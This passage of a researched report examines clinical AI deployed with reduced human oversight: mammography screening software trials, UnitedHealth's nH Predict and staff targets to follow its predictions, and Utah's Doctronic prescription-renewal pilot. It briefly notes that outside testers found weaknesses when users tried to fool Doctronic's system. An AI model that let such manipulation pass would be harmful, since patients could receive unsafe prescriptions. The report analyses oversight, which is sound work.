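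The main test was therefore the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If removing a reader had let dangerous cancers through, many should have appeared in this group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate was no more than 20 per cent higher than that of standard screening. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* reports no direct evidence yet of an effect on survival.

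The trial's design seems to fit Transpara's certified purpose, since it removed the second reader from about 92 per cent of scans but still had a radiologist read every scan. ScreenPoint says it obtained this certification "several years ago" but does not say for which version, so the certified purpose may not have applied to version 1.7.0 when the trial began. Sweden's ethics authority also approved the trial.

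Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, which they call a "beneficial bias". A low score should discourage false alarms, and a high score should prompt a closer look. The trial therefore measured how well radiologists and software performed together, including the effect of any bias towards the score.

### Denmark's Capital Region

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began using Transpara in routine screening on 18 November 2021, a year before MASAI finished enrolling. Vejborg, who heads the programme, writes in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026) that buying and installing the software took three months.

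The region's evidence came from simulations on 114,421 past screenings. When the software read every scan alone, false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In the main simulation, the software alone cleared scans that scored below 5 and recalled women with the highest scores, while radiologists read the rest. This design caught almost as many cancers as double reading and cut false alarms by a quarter. The region then chose a more cautious design in which one radiologist read each low-scoring scan, two read each of the others, and a radiologist always made the final decision.

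In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened afterwards. The share of women recalled fell from 3.09 to 2.46 per cent, the share found to have cancer rose from 0.70 to 0.82 per cent, and radiologists did a third fewer readings.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because other things can change at the same time. Here, the typical gap between screenings had grown by about five months, which gave cancers longer to develop. The longer gap does not seem to explain the whole rise in detection, because in Vejborg's figures detection also rose among women screened after a gap of 2.33 to 2.66 years, from 0.64 to 0.96 per cent. In a larger before-and-after analysis of 270,974 women, Lauritzen and others found that interval cancers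 also became a little less common relative to other cancers.

At first, only scans scoring 5 or less could go to a single radiologist. On 3 May 2022, less than six months after the launch, the region raised the limit to 7. The deployer changed a setting, as the hospital did when it made the potassium tool's orders automatic. Unlike the hospital, the region kept a radiologist on every scan and measured the results. The recall rate fell from 2.72 to 2.29 per cent after the increase. A falling recall rate can mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers, and it takes years of interval-cancer data to tell which.

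Vejborg calls the software the "first reader" for low-scoring scans, while the certified purpose refers to replacing the second reader. The order matters little when a radiologist reads every scan, so this workflow also seems to fit that purpose, though it is again unclear which version the certificate covered.

### Germany's PRAIM study

German programmes kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of the team work for Vara, which makes the AI software. For each scan, the radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one.

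Vara's software tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" on the reading list. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judges one of these scans to be clear, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

The study reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent, with similar recall rates. The unadjusted figures were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for scans tagged normal and switched to another program for the rest, which left more suspicious scans in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI support. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the result less certain than MASAI's.

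Eisemann and colleagues describe the product as certified to display mammograms and sort them in advance to assist radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the study stayed within that description. But the viewer has a tab that presents the scans tagged normal one after another for quick reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag. Spending less time on easy scans can be sensible, but the documented workflow would stay the same even if the median gradually fell to four seconds.

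The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which made up 57 per cent of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. This is a serious argument for no longer having people read those scans. But software that clears a woman by itself is no longer assisting a radiologist, so this workflow would appear to need a different certified purpose.

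### Whether radiologists catch the software's errors

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 and 46 per cent correctly.

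The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, and no patient depended on the answers. In routine screening, radiologists have often disagreed with the software. In PRAIM, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts, and they rejected more than half. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39 per cent of the women with the very highest scores, although they were told to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. These radiologists were clearly not just following the software, though some of the alerts they rejected may have been right.

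Those figures concern scans that the software flagged as suspicious. For a programme that wants to remove readers, the more dangerous mistake is a low score on a scan that shows cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists with AI support found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal. In the comparison group, where radiologists did not see the tag in a viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, almost twice the rate. One explanation is that people read a scan less carefully once software has tagged it normal. If so, the calculation above understates what careful readers would have caught. But the cancer counts are small, the groups were not random, and radiologists with AI support recalled normal-tagged scans slightly more often, which is not what we would expect if they simply deferred to the software.

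A radiologist would find it hard to notice such a lapse because, as with unflagged stroke scans, someone who stopped looking closely would almost always be right. In Denmark, 14 of 53,438 low-scoring scans led to a cancer diagnosis. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year, two-thirds of them low-scoring, would find about one such cancer a year.

Radiologists may also lose skill, though the evidence for this comes mainly from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, groups colonoscopy with breast screening as having the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done without the software, before and after its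 introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after.

The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Reading mammograms is also a different skill from the one the study measured. But the result fits Bainbridge's "irony of automation", and it matters for any programme that, like MASAI, relies on human readers when the software fails.

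### The same change, with and without evidence

Suppose two clinics use the same software. The first formally adopts the Swedish rule, so one radiologist reads each scan that scores below 10. The second officially requires two readers, but its second reader now routinely approves low-scoring scans without opening them. At both clinics, only one radiologist examines each low-scoring scan.

A trial of 105,934 women measured what happens under the first clinic's rule. The second clinic has no such evidence, because nobody tested its habit or even chose to adopt it. It may have no fixed score below which the second reader stops looking, and no plan for scans the software can't process. Its first reader may also take less care because they expect a colleague to look too. If each reader independently skims half of the low-scoring scans, both will skim a quarter of those scans, but the records will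 still show two readers for every woman.

The second clinic's patients might be just as safe, but the clinic could not know this. It could not use MASAI to defend what it does, because the trial tested a different practice.

A trial is also evidence only for the kind of workflow it tested. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD assessed AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rate for one radiologist plus AI as 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 4.5 for two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. This design is good for comparing the accuracy of different combinations of readers, but it can't show whether a radiologist reads differently after years with AI as the only other reader.

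### Other sites and later years

Even a good trial may be weak evidence for a clinic elsewhere. MASAI took place in one part of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine and radiologists who recalled few women by international standards. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* examined 22,673 scans from three makes of machine and found large differences in AI performance between them. Researchers who ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan because the incoming data differed from the earlier data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* therefore recommends continuous monitoring.

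The objection is a good reason to test the software locally before removing a reader, but it does not make a tested change equivalent to a habit. The German and Danish results also make it less likely that MASAI's benefits were peculiar to its four sites, because they come from other countries and, in Germany, from different software. Britain is running its own trial, EDITH, before deciding. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that it will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that AI would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

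Changes over time are harder to deal with because the software is updated. MASAI tested version 1.7.0, and the Danish programme has since moved to a form of version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. Under the Swedish rule, version 2.1 would send more of these cancers to two readers, which is an improvement. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women a rule such as "one reader below 10" covers, even if the rule stays the same.

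An update can also change which mistakes the remaining reader needs to catch. According to Vejborg, all 14 cancers found among low-scoring Danish scans were new or had changed since each woman's last screening. The radiologists could compare the scans with earlier images, but the software could not. Version 2.1.0 can make that comparison, so the cancers it still misses may also be harder for radiologists to spot.

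Radiologists change as well. The increase in cancer detection in MASAI was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had become used to the software and perhaps trusted it more. That trust may have helped them find cancers during the trial's 20 months of screening, but after ten years of low scores that are nearly always right, it could lead them to stop looking closely at scans with low scores. No trial has yet run long enough to test this.

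## Insurance coverage predictions and pressure on staff to follow them

More than half of the Americans eligible for Medicare now get their benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member. Many members go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation, for example after a broken leg. The insurer decides how long it will pay for this, and each extra day costs it money.

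A program called nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict a length of stay and a discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). It belongs to naviHealth, a company that a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in May 2020 and that also works for other insurers. No regulator approved nH Predict as a medical device. The promise that a person decides comes instead from Medicare's rules and from UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions.

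### How the prediction reaches a coverage decision

UnitedHealth presents nH Predict as a planning guide and denies that it decides coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), about 2,000 naviHealth care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

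Coordinators use the prediction earlier, to help choose the date when they will collect the patient's records and either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a medical director. The company adds that coordinators set this schedule by their own clinical judgement, so by its account the software only informs them.

At least one case doesn't fit this account well. In March 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described the records of a patient named Walter. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, and one record can't show how common this was. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the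 patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17.

### The targets that STAT reported

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the days predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. STAT's summary of its series, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk dismissal. STAT reported both targets from documents, but the threat of dismissal seems to rest largely on what employees told its reporters. Senate staff repeat the claim about targets but cite STAT, so their report is not independent confirmation.

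For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is four hours. But STAT calls this an "overall" target, so naviHealth may have measured it across many patients, with short stays offsetting long ones. Suppose a coordinator has 40 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, a total of 680 days. A 3 per cent target allows about 20 extra days, and a 1 per cent target about seven. One patient with an infected wound could use up all seven, and the next patient who needed more time could have it only if another left earlier than predicted.

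Suppose also that the software is right on average, but that stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of five days. The total for 40 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 32 days (5 × √40) by chance, and would fall within seven days of the prediction only about one time in six. Across a whole company these differences would largely cancel out, and a 1 per cent target might be realistic, but a single coordinator could meet it regularly only by steering the length of stays towards the prediction.

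Insurers have a legitimate reason to compare stays with predictions. A coordinator whose patients all stay much longer than similar patients elsewhere may be approving unnecessary days, and the comparison could prompt an audit. In an audit, the coordinator could show that the patients needed the time, whereas a target enforced by discipline penalises the coordinator for the extra days whatever the reason.

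### How a target removes discretion

The target can affect which patients' cases a doctor reviews. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted discharge date. Without a target, the coordinators approve more days for 80 of them and refer 20 to a medical director. With a target, the coordinators refer 50, because approvals count against them and referrals do not. If the medical directors still deny 60 per cent of referrals, denials rise from 12 to 30. A medical director, who is a doctor, has signed each denial without looking at a prediction.

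UnitedHealth's statement that its doctors do not rely on nH Predict could therefore be true even if the predictions were causing denials.

This example assumes that the doctors keep denying the same share of cases. But the coordinators would have approved the 30 additional patients, so a doctor who judged each case independently should approve most of them, and the denial rate should fall. If it stayed at 60 per cent, either the coordinators had been too generous before or the doctors weren't looking closely. An outside auditor could test this with the predicted date, the referral and the outcome for each patient.

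A coordinator may know that the prediction is wrong for a particular patient and follow it anyway, for fear of losing a job. The usual remedies for automation bias, such as better explanations from the software, would not help with this. The override rate also means little, because management has in effect capped it in advance. As with sepsis alerts, staff who follow the software can make it look more accurate than it is, in this case by ending coverage on the predicted day.

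### The Senate's denial figures

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate subcommittee published denial rates for the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The rates for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, cover prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve an admission beforehand.

| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
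| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three combined | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all types of care barely moved, from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent.

This finding is based on the company's own data, but it does not show that nH Predict caused the increase. The figures cover patients refused admission, whereas the targets STAT reported concerned patients already in a facility. The rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests for UnitedHealthcare. But the rates for the other two types of facility rose by 28 and 30 percentage points, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those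 facilities. If that is true, something else must have contributed to the increase.

The tool's role in admissions is also disputed. According to notes for a January 2022 presentation, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 court filing, the company said coordinators had not used the tool for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which suggests they used it for some part before then.

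The Senate's best evidence that software can affect human reviewers concerns a different program. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Committee minutes recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and attributed the increase to evidence the original reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, and clinicians still made the denials. But the company knew from its own test that a tool could lead clinicians to deny care more often even if it had no power to deny care itself.

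### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. The estate and other patients and families sued in November 2023. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to end or deny care without regard to medical need. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has decided whether it is true.

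In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The case is therefore now about who or what made the decision, rather than whether Lokken needed more care. This question is close to whether autonomy drift occurred, although UnitedHealth could argue that a doctor's signature is enough to satisfy the contract.

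The plaintiffs then asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated its staff. UnitedHealth objected that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called documents about coordinators "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce those dating back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, March 2026). The company must also hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code.

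The case is moving slowly. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), by August nobody had given a deposition on the facts, and the parties had not argued over whether the case could proceed as a class action. They were disputing a new theory of damages, that UnitedHealth had misled Medicare to obtain higher payment rates.

Other insurers face similar suits. Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, is defending a class action on nearly identical facts. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

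### What reversals on appeal can show

The Lokken plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed nH Predict denials are reversed, which has led to headlines about a "90% error rate". They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. The appeals would not show whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

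Patients who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But a confused patient with no relatives nearby may have a strong case and never appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since an appeal can bring in records the reviewer never saw.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, has better figures than the lawsuit. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials appealed. The insurers therefore reversed about 171 of every 1,000 denials, or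 17 per cent. That is a much more informative minimum for the share of wrong denials than the lawsuit's figures provide, though the true share could be anywhere between 17 per cent and almost all.

This rate is high even for appeals. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives reversal rates of 36 and 43 per cent for the other two types of facility.

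NaviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when insurers reviewed requests themselves, and the insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. These results reflect poorly on naviHealth but are weak evidence against nH Predict, because they concern admissions, and the company says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for admissions a year earlier. If that is true, naviHealth's reviewers were not using the algorithm when they made the denials that insurers later reversed.

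An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without making fairer decisions. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. Senate staff suspected that the company might take more care over patients likely to appeal than over wrongful denials in general. To find the true error rate, independent doctors would need to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

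### What Medicare and the states require

Medicare requires insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or another professional with suitable expertise must also review any denial on grounds of medical necessity, according to Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, clarified how the rules apply to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but it can't end care based on "that prediction alone". It must reassess the patient before giving notice, according to the passage quoted in AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule*.

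This rules out stopping payment on day 17 just because the software predicted 17 days. It does not cover a coordinator who reassesses the patient on day 17, knowing that another approval would mean missing the target. Senate staff criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing the reassessment. Insurers must already have committees that oversee coverage reviews, and the staff recommended that these committees write rules to prevent such influence. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used and who took part in each decision, because it thought the benefit did not justify the effort.

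California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a doctor or another qualified professional deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may not rely solely on group data or replace a clinician's decision. The law also requires periodic review of the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and lets state regulators inspect it. The review requirement comes closest to a check on how staff use a prediction, but its purpose is to improve accuracy and reliability, and the law does not mention staff targets. The law probably doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage either, because federal law overrides most state rules there. Arizona and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also allow only people to deny care. A European court went further than these laws, ruling that a score can itself count as a decision when others rely on it heavily.

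Federal pressure has grown since the inspector general's reports. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, announced that the two senators had demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on every prior authorisation request, including the type of service and the contractor involved, and to find out why first decisions on nursing facility requests are so often overturned on appeal. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the advice on nursing facilities. The data the inspector general describes would not necessarily show CMS what the software had predicted for a patient or what target the reviewer had to meet.

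## Utah's trial of prescription renewals without a doctor

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's software would renew residents' prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first, but the software is eventually meant to send most of them to the pharmacy by itself. This is planned automation rather than drift, because the state agreed in advance that the doctor's check could be removed in stages. Seven months after the announcement, the software was still in the first stage. The agreement gives no figure for how often doctors must agree with the software before it can move to the next stage.

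### What the state waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend state rules for a company if the agency that enforces them agrees. For this trial, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

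The division promised not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software approved. It also relaxed some telehealth rules. A doctor's name therefore appears on prescriptions that no doctor has seen, though Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI system. The agreement waives no federal law, and injured patients can still sue.

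### How a renewal proceeds

The software covers about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It doesn't cover controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal. If Surescripts shows a newer dose, the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, the software passes the patient to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and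 pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

### From full review to sampling

The signed agreement sets out three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In stage 1, the software only recommends. From stage 2, it acts alone, because the doctor reviews the prescription after it has gone out. A pharmacist can still question the prescription.

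In January, Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state later changed the agreement to match the reports. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to stage 2 separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because, under the original terms, 250 renewals of blood pressure pills could have allowed blood thinners to move to stage 2 as well.

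But 250 is only a count, and although the agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software, it sets no minimum rate. The AI office must approve the move to stage 2. It will base its decision partly on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, though it has also started an independent evaluation.

Utah has been stricter with two newer pilots in which software diagnoses patients and starts treatment. The software can act before a doctor reviews the case only if it has agreed with doctors in at least 95 per cent of cases and never missed a rule that should have stopped it. After a severe adverse event, a doctor must again review every case first. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic return to prior review. The AI office can change or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but someone there has to notice a problem and decide to act.

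### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors. If the software makes such errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is

(1 − *p*)^250.

That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent. So 250 cases without an error give 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

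Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 240 dangerous prescriptions. The true rate may be far lower, but the first stage is too small to show that.

| True rate of dangerous errors | Chance that 250 cases contain none | Clean cases needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
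| 1 in 100 | 8% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | About 30,000 |

Another 1,000 clean cases in stage 2 would lower the limit to about 0.24 per cent, but by then the software would already have acted alone for 1,000 patients.

The calculation is also valid only if later cases resemble the reviewed ones. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are much stronger blood thinners. If the state groups drugs by those classes, this class could reach 250 reviewed renewals with very few for the riskier drugs.

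The upper limit of 1.2 per cent also depends on doctors spotting every error. If they catch only four in five, it rises to 1.5 per cent. Doctors also work from the information the software has collected, so both may miss the risk if a patient forgets to mention signs of bleeding.

Sampling in stage 3 would be a weak way to find rare errors. If the software made 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5 per cent sample would miss all ten in about 60 per cent of months. Complaints and injury reports might reveal some of them, but only after patients had received the drugs.

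The first stage can still reveal common mistakes, such as misreading labels or ignoring drug interactions. Leaving the riskiest drugs off the list is a more sensible way to address rare and severe harms than waiting for 30,000 clean cases.

### The first results

Utah published five months of results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages and notes that the sample was small. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information on the other six or so. They thought about 19 of the 28 referrals were appropriate and about nine were overly cautious.

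Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and the state also reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all cases. This second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals that the first doctor had approved. Doctronic would meet the 95 per cent standard for the newer pilots only if the 97 per cent figure were used.

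The state reasonably replies that doctors also disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That shows the software is about as predictable as a colleague, but two doctors can agree on a renewal that later harms the patient.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to fool the system. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The office did not yet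 have robust evidence of benefits.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help the nine patients in 100 whose referral was overly cautious. But the software would then decide cases it used to refer, and the agreement doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after such a change. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first faced, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI office says it welcomes caution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

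The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's FAQ said that any continuation needed a new decision, but it didn't say whether the office had made one.

### Doctors' objections and the state's changes

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued in their letter that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years.

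The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer about safety in April, but it didn't address the board's worry about what would happen when the reviews stopped. The AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Much of the dispute is about missing information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests or a new diagnosis. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. About 22 per cent of adults in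 the state have no primary care provider, and people who run out of medicine can also come to harm. But the office concedes that missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are the ones the pilot covers.

As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline. Requiring one or the other would have been safer for patients who agreed, but could have shut out the people the pilot was meant to help.

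The memo is less convincing on the drug list. It defends the list partly by saying that it excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes that patients on the blood thinner apixaban or the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone have laboratory results on file. It also proposes asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner and referring any "yes" to a doctor. In July, Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, was still worried about blood thinners. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' conditions have often changed after six months (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital from the list.

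The memo also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Yet IT Brief UK quotes Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk" and reports that the company had bought malpractice insurance covering its AI. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, and its FAQ now says companies in the programme can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

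The American Medical Association has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Supporters of the pilot suspect that doctors are protecting their incomes. Mello takes a middle position in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, arguing that the pilot deserves serious analysis because many long-term prescriptions change little and renewals add unpaid work for overloaded doctors.

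### Other pilots

Utah has approved two more renewal pilots. August AI runs one, and Legion Health runs the other, which is limited to psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The two pilots with the stricter standard are Nolla Health's, which diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it, and Expect Fitness's, which offers physical therapy exercises. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

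Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in states including Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs in Utah, and eventually to write new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as some for antibiotics. A new prescription would be a much larger step than a renewal, because no doctor would have chosen the drug.

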